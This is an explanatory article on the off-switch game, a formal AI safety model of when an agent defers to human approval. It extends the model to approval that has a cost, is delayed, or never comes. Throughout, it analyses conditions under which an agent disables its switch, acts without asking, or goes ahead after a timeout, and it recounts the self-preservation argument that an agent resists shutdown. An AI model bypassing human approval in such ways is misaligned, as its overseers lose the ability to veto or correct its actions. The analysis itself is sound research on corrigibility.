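# Off-switch games with costly or delayed human approval

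## Why does the off-switch game predict that an agent will wait for approval?

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model from AI safety research of a single decision by an artificial agent. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human approve or stop it. The game's best-known result is that an agent which aims to serve the human, but is unsure what the human wants, does best to propose the action and wait. The short proof assumes that waiting has no drawbacks. Real approval takes time and someone's attention, so it matters whether the result holds without that assumption.

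The game grew out of a worry that machines might resist being shut down. In a 1951 BBC radio lecture, Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way for people to keep thinking machines in check, which works only if the machine does not prevent it. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any final goal, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later summarised the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Even without a survival instinct, an agent that maximises the chance of delivering coffee will disable its off-switch if that is easy, because being shut down would stop it from delivering the coffee. Others replied that a machine would resist only if somebody had programmed it to protect itself, and philosophers still dispute how widely Omohundro's argument applies.

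In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a fourth colleague turned this mostly informal dispute into a decision problem with a solution. The paper appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of IJCAI, a large AI conference.

### Players, moves and payoffs

The human in the game has preferences and acts on them, but cannot write them down correctly in advance. The agent's goal is to maximise the human's utility, and it starts out unsure what that utility is. Write U for the value to the human of the action the agent has in mind, with switching off set at 0. The human knows U. The agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

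- Acting directly, written a, bypasses the human, whether by disabling the switch or in some other way. The payoff is U.
- Waiting, written w(a), means telling the human about the planned action and leaving the decision there. The payoff is U if the human approves and 0 if the human stops the agent.
- Switching off, written s, pays 0.

Wängberg and colleagues stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that the model fits any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, even if the "switch" doesn't cut any power.

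Both players receive the same payoff, so the off-switch game is an assistance game. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described an assistance game as one in which a person and an AI system share the person's goal, but the person knows the goal and the system has to learn it through their interaction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the simplest formal version, called CIRL, as a game played over a series of steps. At each step, the human and the agent both act and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter only the human can observe. If such an agent learns that someone likes coffee in the morning, it makes coffee for that person but does not start to want coffee itself. The off-switch game is a version of CIRL with only one proposal and one reply, in which U is the hidden parameter.

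In the off-switch game, an agent is "corrigible" in the narrow sense that it chooses waiting over acting directly. Nate Soares and colleagues, in a 2015 paper on the shutdown problem, used the word for agents that let people switch them off, and other writers have since required more than that. The 2015 paper tried to get such behaviour by adding terms to the agent's utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read it as obtaining, at best, an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The off-switch game was an attempt to give the agent a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

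### The proof

Suppose the human is rational, in the sense of approving the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then pays U whenever U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0), so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. An agent that does not wait has to pick one option to cover every value U might have. It gets E[U] from acting directly and 0 from switching off, and the better of these is max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference:

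Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Therefore, Δ cannot be negative.

Waiting beats acting directly by E[max(−U, 0)], the average loss that the human's veto prevents. It beats switching off by E[max(U, 0)], the average gain that the human's approval allows. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. If the agent gives some probability to U being above 0 and some to its being below, both amounts are positive, so Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the single best option. This is Theorem 1 of the paper, and it holds for any distribution that meets this condition.

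*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses a numerical example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice but does not know how she would feel about it. For Rob, U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and +60. There is a 60% chance that Alice would approve, in which case U averages 30, and a 40% chance that she would refuse, in which case U averages −20.

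| Rob's option | If Alice would approve (60%) | If Alice would refuse (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly, a | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Wait, w(a) | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Switch off, s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without Alice's answer, Rob should book, since booking has an expected value of 10 and not booking has a value of 0. With her answer, the expected value rises to 18, so Δ is 8, which is the 40% chance of a bad booking times its average harm of 20.

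The theorem determines the sign of Δ but not its size. Neth also considers a more confident Rob, for whom U is spread evenly between −10 and +90. This Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5, so he still waits, but the incentive is only half a unit. For any even spread with mean m and half-width h, where m lies between 0 and h, the incentive is (h − m)²/(4h). With the mean held at 10, widening the range to between −90 and +110 raises Δ from 8 to 20.25, while narrowing it to between −10 and +30 lowers Δ to 1.25. The incentive grows with the agent's uncertainty and shrinks as the expected value of the action moves away from zero in either direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern for bell-shaped beliefs.

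The paper's simulations give designers a reason not to make agents as uncertain as possible. In them, an agent serves customers whose preferences vary, and it sees a noisy signal of what each one wants. The agent produces the most value when it is as uncertain as correct probabilistic reasoning from the signal would make it. Past a certain point, more uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait but lowers the value the agent produces, and the loss is steeper when the agent has many actions to choose from.

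### Why uncertainty matters here and usually does not

An agent that is unsure of its reward and can't learn more about it acts just as it would if it were certain the reward equaled its average. Rob, cut off from Alice, would therefore act just like an assistant that is certain the hotel is worth 10. Theorem 1 seems at odds with this standard fact about planning, but the off switch gives Rob a way to learn more. Rob is unsure of U, and Alice's decision carries information about U because it depends on it.

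Without that dependence, the agent has no incentive to wait. If Alice approved or refused by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 5, half of what booking is worth, and Rob should book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human who decides at random to lightning, because the agent learns nothing from a shutdown unrelated to the action's merits and so can never have a positive reason to wait for one. An agent that is already certain of U also gains nothing from a rational human's answer, so its Δ is exactly zero, and it has no reason to wait for a human who might get the answer wrong.

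*The Off-Switch Game* calls its reasoning exactly analogous to a theorem about free information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 and Frank Ramsey had sketched in an unpublished manuscript of the 1920s. The theorem says that a decision-maker who can look at evidence at no cost before choosing never expects to do worse by looking. Skyrms's proof in *The Value of Knowledge* depends on the order of two operations, adding payoffs and picking the largest. In the hotel example, with each payoff weighted by its probability, booking contributes 18 from the cases in which Alice would approve and −8 from those in which she would refuse, while switching off contributes 0 from both. Someone who chooses before hearing her answer adds up the figures for each option and takes the larger total, which is 10. Someone who chooses afterwards takes the larger figure for each answer and then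 adds them, which gives 18 + 0 = 18. The second method never gives a lower result than the first, and it gives a higher one whenever different answers call for different choices.

Neth points out that the likeness is limited, because Good's decision-maker chooses freely after hearing the evidence, while an agent that waits hands the choice to the human and cannot book the hotel after a "no". This makes no difference if the human is rational, since a refusal then proves that U is negative and the agent would not want to go on, but it matters if the human can be wrong.

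### What the result assumes

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he regards assistance games mainly as an analytical tool, and that building then-current systems as solutions to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk. The off-switch game should be treated the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered it, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a simple model of messier situations. They expected its main lesson to carry over to those situations, but whether it does depends on five assumptions.

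- There is one round, with one proposal and one reply. The authors named a version with a sequence of decisions as future work.
- The human is rational and knows U. The authors relaxed this themselves, in a second theorem about a noisy human, who sometimes approves bad actions or stops good ones.
- The human's reply is the only source of information about U. The authors called this an important limitation: an agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.
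- The agent's beliefs are sound, in that its starting distribution over U is the one U really comes from. The authors left the effects of a mistaken model to future work.
- Approval is free and immediate. An action that goes ahead after approval is worth exactly U, the same as if the agent had never asked.

The requirement that the human knows U is demanding, because U depends on what the action will do as well as on what the human likes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in which each side knows something the other does not. An agent has code that would delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. The older code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and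 −1 on version 2.0, while the newer code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. If the agent always asks, the human's best reply is to approve only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. If the agent runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. This is the best plan even though the human is perfectly rational, and it has the agent bypass the switch half the time.

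The original paper relaxes or marks as a limit every assumption in the list except free and immediate approval. It does mention several ways to complicate the game: penalizing the agent for disabling the switch, giving it more options, leaving the human unsure of its plans, and adding a second human. A penalty for disabling the switch would only strengthen the case for waiting, whereas a penalty for asking or a delay before the answer weakens it.

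Good's theorem has the same weakness. Skyrms notes that its proof assumes the experiment doesn't change the world or the available options. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when it is needed, says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Asking for approval can similarly use up an opportunity if the last room is taken while Alice is deciding. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game depend on human feedback being free.

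## What changes when each request for approval has a fixed cost?

Suppose Rob's question about the hotel has a cost for Alice, because she has to stop what she is doing, read the message and think about it. Let c be this cost, in the same units as U, and assume she incurs it whether she says yes or no. Delay is a separate problem, because it can reduce the value of the booking itself.

Acting directly is still worth E[U] and switching off is still worth 0, because neither involves a question. Waiting is now worth E[max(U, 0)] − c, so Rob should wait only if

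E[max(U, 0)] − c > max(E[U], 0)

Subtracting max(E[U], 0) from both sides and adding c gives Δ > c. The incentive to wait, Δ, is therefore also the most that an answer is worth to an agent with those beliefs.

In the hotel example, Δ is 8. If asking costs 5, waiting is worth 13, which is more than the 10 Rob expects from booking, so he asks. If asking costs 12, waiting is worth only 6, so he books. He gives up an answer worth 8 but spares Alice an interruption that costs her 12, so she is 4 better off on average. There is still a 40% chance that she would have refused the hotel he booked. If Rob is unsure of the asking cost c, he can use its expected value, because Alice bears the cost whatever she answers.

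### How much doubt is enough

When approval was free, a one-in-a-million chance that Alice would object was enough to make waiting Rob's best option. Once c is above zero, his best option depends on how uncertain he is. For an even spread with mean m ≥ 0 and half-width h, setting (h − m)²/(4h) equal to c and solving for h shows that Rob asks only if h exceeds m + 2c + 2√(c(c + m)). For m = 10, the thresholds are as follows.

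| Asking cost c | Rob asks if his range for U is wider than | Chance of a refusal at that width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 20 | 0% |
| 0.01 | −0.65 to 20.65 | 3% |
| 5 | −27.3 to 47.3 | 37% |
| 12 | −56.5 to 76.5 | 42% |

A cost of 0.01 is a thousandth of what Rob expects the booking to be worth. It still makes him book without asking unless he sees at least a 3% chance that Alice would say no.

By Rob's estimate, such a small cost does little damage. He skips the question only when Δ is no greater than c, so Alice loses no more on average from his not asking than she would have lost from the interruption. However, any positive c removes the guarantee that he will ask.

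### Optimistic and pessimistic agents

When the cost of asking outweighs its benefit, the agent takes the better of its two other options, acting if E[U] is above 0 and switching off otherwise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* gives this rule for any agent whose Δ is negative, for instance because the human is unreliable. The rule still applies when asking has a fixed cost, because subtracting that cost from the value of waiting does not change the choice between acting and switching off.

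Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, mentions a mirror image of the hotel example in which U lies anywhere between −60 and +40. The average is −10, so Rob would drop the plan if he could not ask. Alice would approve with a probability of 40%, and the hotel would then be worth 20 to her on average, so a free question is worth 8, as before. At a cost of 5, Rob asks. At a cost of 12, he drops the plan, so Alice avoids a hotel she would hate but may miss one she would have liked.

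A cost of asking leads an agent to act without approval only when it expects the action to do good. Unfortunately, this is usually the case, because by the time an agent could ask for approval, it has normally searched through possible plans and found one that it expects to help.

### How fast the incentive falls with confidence

An even spread simplifies the arithmetic, but real beliefs seldom have such sharp cutoffs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ for a normal (bell-shaped) belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Δ also has a short formula here if the human is rational.

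Take μ to be positive, so that the agent's next best option is to act. Δ is then the average loss that the human's veto prevents, E[max(−U, 0)]. Write U as μ + σZ, where Z follows the standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The human vetoes the action whenever Z is below −μ/σ, and each veto saves −μ − σZ. Write φ(x) for the height of the standard curve at x and Φ(x) for the probability that Z is below x. The −μ part of the saving contributes −μΦ(−μ/σ). The −σZ part contributes σφ(μ/σ), because the integral of zφ(z) from minus infinity up to −x is −φ(x). If μ is negative, the agent's next best option is to switch off, and the same steps applied to E[max(U, 0)] give the mirror image. One formula covers both cases:

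Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

The second theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*, which covers noisy humans, gives the same expression when the noise shrinks to zero. The paper interprets the subtracted term as the agent's expected loss if the human overruled it just as often but at random.

| Mean μ | Chance that the action is harmful | Δ, the highest cost worth paying | Δ as a share of the action's expected value |
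|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40σ | (expected value is 0) |
| σ | 16% | 0.083σ | 8.3% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.0085σ | 0.42% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 0.0004σ | 0.013% |

Δ is above zero in every row, so the agent always waits when approval is free. If approval has a fixed cost, the agent should wait only when Δ is at least as large as that cost. Raising the mean by one standard deviation divides Δ by about 5 the first time, about 10 the second and about 22 the third. An agent that expects a plan to be worth 300, with a standard deviation of 100, should ask for approval only if it costs no more than 0.04, and almost any real interruption costs more than that.

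Δ depends on how far the belief extends into bad outcomes, as well as on its mean and standard deviation. For the more confident Rob, who thinks U lies between −10 and +90, Δ is 0.5. A bell-shaped belief with the same mean and standard deviation gives about 1.1, because it also assigns some probability to values below −10.

### A small chance of a disaster

Suppose Rob finds the room on an unfamiliar website. If the site is genuine, the booking is worth 10. There is a small chance, p, that the site is a fraud that would empty Alice's savings, a loss of 10,000. Alice would recognise the fraud at a glance. Booking looks worthwhile on average if p is below about 1 in 1,000. In that case, Δ is the average loss that her veto prevents, or 10,000p.

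If Rob puts p at 1 in 1,250, booking is worth about 2 to him on average and Alice's answer is worth 8. He therefore asks when the cost of asking is 5, even though he is more than 99.9% sure that she would say yes. In the last row of the table above, the chance of harm was higher, at about 1 in 740, but the agent had almost no reason to ask because the harm was likely to be slight. If the possible harm is large enough, asking can be worth the cost even when the agent is almost certain of approval.

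They can do so only up to a limit. Once p rises above 1 in 1,000, booking no longer looks good on average, so Rob would drop the plan if he couldn't ask. An answer is then worth the gain that a "yes" would allow, which is just under 10. Making the disaster ten times worse would not raise that figure, since Rob can avoid any disaster without asking by dropping the plan. If asking costs 12, he never asks. He books if p is below 1 in 1,000 and drops the plan if it is above.

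Whether Rob asks then depends on the probability he assigns to fraud. If asking costs 5, he asks only when he puts that probability above 1 in 2,000. If the real chance of fraud is 1 in 1,250 and Rob puts it at 1 in 10,000, he books without asking, and each such booking saves Alice 5 but loses her 8 on average. He would be slow to learn this from experience, because he has a better than even chance of making 800 of these bookings without meeting a fraud.

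### Is it a fault if the agent stops asking?

Russell is confident that the connection between an agent's uncertainty and its deference will survive complications such as a cost for asking. This cost is the first complication he adds to the hotel example, which involves a robot called Robbie and a woman called Harriet. He assumes Robbie knows that Harriet values her time. Robbie is then less inclined to bother her when he is nearly certain what she wants, and the larger the cost, the more uncertain he has to be before he asks. Russell writes, "This is as it should be." He adds that if Harriet is very grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be too surprised when Robbie occasionally does something she doesn't like.

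By the standard of an assistance game, Rob is right not to ask when asking costs 12, because Alice's time counts toward the utility they share. Asking would leave her with 6 on average instead of 10.

When approval is free, an agent does not need accurate beliefs in order to defer to a rational human. A fixed cost also removes this advantage. For example, U might be equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and +60, while Rob believes the range is −10 to +90. With free approval he asks anyway, and his mistake does no harm. If asking costs 5, he compares that cost with a Δ of 0.5 and books without asking, although under the true range Alice would have been 3 better off on average if he had asked.

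Neth makes a similar objection to the off-switch game, but his doesn't depend on approval having a cost. He asks whether AI agents would meet the conditions of the theorem about free information, on which the game's result rests. One condition is that the agent maximises expected utility. Some decision theories drop this condition and let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and others let it use imprecise probabilities. Designers might have good reasons to build such agents, since many people are averse to risk or to unknown odds. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down even free evidence, because one of those outcomes is that the evidence misleads it.

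Another condition is that the agent is certain it will revise its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Neth doubts that any real agent could be certain of this. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a real system would only approximate it, and any physical system has reason to suspect that its updating might go wrong. If an agent gives even a small probability to such a failure, there is at least one possible situation in which it does best to refuse free information. The result doesn't establish how common such situations are.

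The theorem also assumes that learning is free. Neth points out that this assumption could fail if, for example, Rob's proposal changes what Alice wants. He sets such complications aside, though he says they might be important, and he does not model the cost of Alice's attention.

Neth's other argument keeps all the conditions of the theorem but lets Alice's answer be misleading. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, in either direction, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε to the confident Rob. He expects 40 from booking, so booking is better once ε passes about 1.2%. Neth argues that even if errors are rarer than this, a sufficiently confident Rob will book without asking, as long as the error rate is above zero.

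Neth concedes that a Rob with reasonable starting beliefs acts rationally when he skips the question. He worries about a Rob with strange ones. The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly, since the agent would defer anyway. If deference depends on the agent's starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, and Neth presumes that this is equally hard. The hotel example with the mistaken range shows that his argument also applies when asking has a cost, even if Alice never makes an error. In the special case where approval is free, most details of Rob's beliefs don't matter.

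Russell discusses an agent with bad starting beliefs, but not in connection with cost. If Robbie rules out Harriet's real preferences from the start, he may grow more and more certain of something false and stop asking for permission. Russell's remedy is to always leave some probability, however small, on every logically possible preference. When approval is free and the human is rational, any probability of harm, however small, is enough to keep the agent asking. When approval has a cost, a very small probability of harm may leave Δ below c, in which case the agent doesn't ask and never hears the answer that would have corrected it.

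### The same rule in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning have long studied systems that may decline to answer. Chow (1970) analysed a version in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount between 0 and one half for declining. If the penalty for declining is 0.1, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study systems that can hand a case to a human expert, such as a radiologist, who can also be wrong. The expected loss from deferring is the expert's chance of error, plus an optional query cost that can vary from case to case. The best policy is to defer when the system's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the query cost.

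In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that deferring when the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the query cost differs from deferring wherever the system is least sure. Suppose a system is 80% sure of its reading of one X-ray, and the radiologist gets such images right 95% of the time. If a correct reading is worth 1, deferring is worthwhile at any query cost up to 0.15. On a second image the system is only 60% sure, but the radiologist does no better, so deferring isn't worthwhile at any query cost above zero.

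The off-switch game fits this rule if "loss" means the amount by which a choice falls short of the best choice for each value of U. In the original hotel example, booking directly loses Alice 8 on average and a rational Alice's own decision loses nothing, so Rob should defer if 8 exceeds c. The rule also covers Neth's error-prone Alice. For the confident Rob, acting without asking loses 0.5 on average and Alice's errors lose 41ε, so he should ask only if 0.5 exceeds 41ε + c. With an error rate of 1%, her errors lose 0.41, so c must be below 0.09. Alice's errors and the cost of asking both reduce the benefit of asking, so together they may lead an agent to act without asking even when neither would be enough alone.

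Mozannar and Sontag assume a collection of past cases that contains both the expert's decisions and the right answers, from which a system can learn when the expert tends to do better. Rob has no such collection for a new kind of decision, so his estimate of what he would lose by booking comes from the same beliefs that might be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag also argue that a system should learn to classify and to defer at the same time. If the expert already handles one group of cases perfectly, a simple classifier works best when it specialises in the rest, and it will not do this if its designers train it first and add the option of deferring afterwards.

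A related rule determines when an agent should stop asking a person what they want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and from questions about a person's preferences. Before each question, the robot searches for the one with the largest expected information gain minus the cost to the human, and it stops asking if that value is negative. Lin and colleagues describe a similar test for agents that ask users to clarify their instructions.

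However, information gain can be high even when Δ is zero. If Rob thinks U lies anywhere between +10 and +90, he has a lot to learn about how much Alice would like the hotel, but he already knows she would approve. Δ is therefore zero, and asking for approval is worth nothing unless the answer helps him with a later decision. An information-gain rule could still lead him to ask, and its designers also have to decide how much of a person's time one unit of information is worth.

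### Who pays for the question

The robot in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* accounts for the cost of its questions to the human. Russell's argument also depends on counting this cost, because the time spent answering is Harriet's. In an assistance game, the cost is part of the utility that the human and agent share, so an agent that takes it into account is still working for the human.

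A developer can also penalize an agent for asking without measuring whether anyone minds. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a household robot assistant that decides at each step whether to help at once or first ask what the person needs. In tests with simulated people, it generally helped more accurately than versions that could not ask. To judge whether a robot asks too much, the paper introduces the Clarification Utility score, which divides the share of steps with correct help by one plus the average number of questions per step.

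This score penalizes questions heavily. A robot that never asks and gives the right help 60% of the time scores 0.6. A robot that asks one question at every step and always gives the right help ranks lower, at 0.5, even if each question takes the person only two seconds to answer. One more question improves the score only if it raises the chance of correct help by more than the current score. At a score of 0.5, a question has to add more than 50 percentage points. The implied penalty for asking also rises as the robot gets better at its job, regardless of how much the person minds answering. He and colleagues offer the score as a way to compare robots, and a rough penalty for questions may be good enough for that. An agent that used the score to decide when to seek approval would set its threshold for asking in the wrong place.

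In the hotel example, suppose that answering costs Alice only 1, but Rob's developer deducts 12 from his task score for each question. If Rob maximises the score, he books without asking, just as he would if the interruption really cost Alice 12. Booking would then be better for her, because it is worth 10 and asking would be worth only 6. But when the interruption costs 1, asking is worth 17, so the deduction leaves her 7 worse off on average. The two are also no longer playing an assistance game, because Rob's payoff contains a term that Alice's does not. Russell's defence of the agent that stops asking does not apply to this Rob. A deduction that is too small causes the opposite error. If an interruption costs Alice 12 and the developer deducts nothing, Rob asks every time, which leaves her 4 worse off on average than if he just booked.

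## What changes when the answer is slow or may never come?

Alice pays a fixed cost of asking whether she approves or refuses. A delay is different, because it does damage only if she approves. A refusal leaves her with 0 whenever it comes, but an approved booking may be worth less by the time Rob can make it. The delay factor, δ, is the share of an action's value that is left when the answer arrives, so waiting is worth

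δE[max(U, 0)]

In the hotel example, waiting is worth 18δ and booking at once is worth 10. Rob waits if δ is above 10/18, or about 0.56, so he accepts losing up to 44% of the hotel's value to get Alice's answer. The more confident Rob, who thinks U lies between −10 and +90, compares 40.5δ with 40 and accepts a loss of only 1.2%. For any agent that expects the action to do good, the largest acceptable loss is Δ divided by E[max(U, 0)].

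### How long Rob can wait

To turn δ into hours, suppose the booking loses value at a continuous rate of 5% an hour. After t hours, δ is e^(−0.05t), which falls to 10/18 at t = ln(1.8)/0.05, or about 11.8 hours. Rob asks if Alice always replies sooner than that. The more confident Rob doesn't ask if the reply would take more than 15 minutes.

Response times usually vary, so suppose instead that the delay follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a reply in the next hour is the same however long Rob has already waited. If the delay averages T hours, the average of δ is 1/(1 + 0.05T). This is above 10/18 when T is below 16 hours, so Rob tolerates a longer average delay when the delay is random than when it is fixed.

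The value falls quickly at first and more slowly later, so a reply that comes an hour early saves more value than one that comes an hour late loses. A reply that always takes 11.8 hours leaves 56% of the value. If the reply is equally likely to come at once or after 23.5 hours, the average delay is the same, but an average of about 65% of the value is left.

A deadline can reverse this. Suppose the hotel keeps the room at full value for 12 hours and then releases it. If the reply always takes 10 hours, the room loses no value, and waiting is worth 18. If reply times are exponentially distributed with an average of 10 hours, 30% of replies miss the deadline, and waiting is worth only 12.6.

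In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of a clarification changed over the course of long tasks carried out by AI agents. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the task, while clarifying an input stayed useful until roughly the halfway point. Asking for any clarification after the midpoint gave worse results than never asking. A delay factor between 0 and 1 can't represent this last finding, because it can shrink the value of a late answer to zero but can't make it negative. The experiments measured clarifications rather than approvals, so they don't directly estimate δ for Rob.

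### A slow answer does not deter a pessimistic agent

An agent that expects its action to have zero or negative value (E[U] ≤ 0) would switch off if it could not ask. Waiting for an answer is worth δE[max(U, 0)] to the agent, which is above 0 as long as some value is left after the delay (δ > 0) and the action has some chance of being good. Under those conditions, the agent asks no matter how slow the answer is.

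In the mirror image of the hotel example, where U lies between −60 and +40, waiting is worth 8δ. If the hotel loses 5% of its value every hour, only about 0.02% remains after a week, but Rob still asks because his alternatives are worth zero or less. A fixed cost of 12 made this Rob drop the plan without asking. Delay alone discourages only optimistic agents from asking, and those agents act without approval when they don't ask.

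Cost and delay together can stop Rob from asking even when neither would alone. In the original example, waiting is worth 13 with an asking cost of 5 and no delay, and 14.4 with no cost and a delay of four and a half hours (δ = 0.8). Rob would ask in either case. With both the cost and the delay, waiting is worth 9.4, so he books without asking.

### When doing nothing does harm

So far, switching off has been worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose this value for convenience, since adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the best choice. But using 0 makes it hard to see how much a veto is worth when inaction is itself harmful.

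Suppose Alice's last train home has been cancelled. If Rob does nothing, she spends the night in the station, which is worth −20 to her. The hotel is still worth between −40 and +60. She would now approve it whenever it is worth more than −20, which has a probability of 80%. An immediate answer would give her 12 on average, while booking without asking gives her 10. Δ falls from 8 to 2 because vetoing a bad hotel now leaves her in the station.

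Delay makes the difference larger. A late answer reduces the hotel's advantage over the station, but it doesn't make the station any better. The delay factor δ should therefore multiply only the gain over doing nothing, since multiplying the whole payoff would also shrink the harm of a night in the station. That gain averages 30 if Rob books at once and 32 if he can have an immediate answer, so he waits only if 32δ exceeds 30. If δ falls by 5% an hour, he can wait about 1.3 hours, compared with 11.8 hours when Alice was safe at home.

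Waiting can also do harm whatever the human decides, for example when colleagues wait in a meeting room to hear whether the meeting will go ahead. This harm works like an asking cost that grows with time, and it can make even a pessimistic agent prefer to switch off at once.

### What should happen if nobody answers?

A message may never get a reply. Designers then need a timeout rule, and the two simplest are to drop the action and to go ahead with it. Let q be the probability that Alice answers in time, and assume for now that her silence has nothing to do with what she thinks of the hotel and that the booking keeps its full value. If Rob asks, the rules give:

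- Drop it: qE[max(U, 0)]
- Go ahead: qE[max(U, 0)] + (1 − q)E[U]

| Chance of a reply | Book without asking | Ask, then drop it | Ask, then go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.8 | 10.8 |

Rob expects the booking to do good, so by his estimate "go ahead" is worth more than "drop it". "Go ahead" also always gives him a reason to ask, because asking raises the expected value by 8q, where q is the chance that Alice answers. Under "drop it", he asks only if q is above 10/18. Below that, he books without asking, even though the rule is meant to keep him from acting without approval. "Drop it" therefore works only if Rob cannot skip the request.

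The effects are reversed for the pessimistic Rob. Under "Drop it", asking gives him 8q, so he always asks. Under "Go ahead", asking gives him 18q − 10, so when q is below the same threshold of 10/18, he would rather switch off than risk an unanswered request.

When Alice doesn't reply, "go ahead" preserves the value of the opportunity, but "drop it" protects her from Rob's mistakes. If the chance of a reply is 50%, then 20% of the time "go ahead" gives her a hotel she would have refused. If Rob is also wrong about her tastes, and U actually lies between −60 and +40, she gets −1 on average under "go ahead" and 4 under "drop it", though Rob would still estimate these averages at 14 and 9. Under "go ahead", nothing checks Rob's estimate when Alice is silent, even if a mistake could be catastrophic, as with the fraudulent booking site.

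The best rule also depends on what silence means. If Alice always replies when she objects but often ignores messages she agrees with, silence suggests approval, and "go ahead" gives the full 18. If she answers only when she wants something, silence means no. "Drop it" then gives 18, while "go ahead" gives 10, the same as never asking.

### When a waiting agent takes the decision back

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a single decision and did not model time. In their game, once the agent chooses to wait, only the human has a move left, so the agent cannot reverse its choice. But an agent that waits hours for an answer can reconsider at any moment and act without one.

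After some hours of silence, a reply would bring Rob an average gain of 8, while waiting another hour would lose him about 5% of the 10 he could get by booking now, or 0.5. These figures leave out the value the booking has already lost, which reduces both in the same proportion. Rob should therefore keep waiting as long as the chance of a reply in the next hour is above 0.5/8, or 6.25%. That corresponds to an average delay of 16 hours, the limit found earlier.

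If the hourly chance of a reply never changes, Rob's decision doesn't either, so once he starts waiting, he keeps waiting until Alice replies. Usually, though, a long silence makes a reply less likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Alice has her phone, in which case she replies after four hours on average, and a 10% chance that she has left it at home and will never reply. The longer Rob hears nothing, the more likely it is that she left it at home. After 13.2 hours, the chance that she has it has fallen to 25% and the chance of a reply has fallen to 6.25% an hour, at which point Rob stops waiting and books.

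This option makes waiting more valuable to Rob. At the start, waiting for up to 13.2 hours is worth 13.9, compared with 13.5 for waiting indefinitely. But there is a 13% chance that he books without an answer, and Alice would have refused in 40% of those cases.

An agent may also be more willing to ask if it can take the decision back. If there is only a 50% chance that Alice has her phone, committing to wait for her answer is worth 7.5 to Rob, so he would book at once instead. If he can change his mind later, he asks, waits 4.4 hours and books if he has heard nothing, which is worth 10.8. The chance that Alice gets a hotel she would have refused falls from 40% to 27%.

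So an agent that can reconsider sets its own timeout, and an optimistic agent goes ahead when the time runs out. Designers who want it to drop the action instead have to enforce that from outside the agent's own calculation. How long the agent waits before acting also depends on its beliefs about the human's habits. If Rob wrongly thinks that Alice usually replies within an hour, he stops waiting and acts after 4.9 hours in the 90% case. Even when she has her phone, there is a 29% chance that she hasn't answered by then.

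### Two early assistants

Researchers were building software to make these choices well before the off-switch game. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected utility.

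This produces two thresholds. Suppose, in the hotel example, that booking is worth 30 if Alice wants the room and −20 if she doesn't, and that asking her reduces the payoff by 5. Rob should do nothing if the chance that she wants the room is below 17%, ask if it is between 17% and 75%, and book if it is higher. If the answer also takes four and a half hours, he should ask only between 21% and 58%. The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action is more annoying when the user is absorbed in something else, so the agent should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if the agent does nothing, so the agent should be willing to act when it is less sure.

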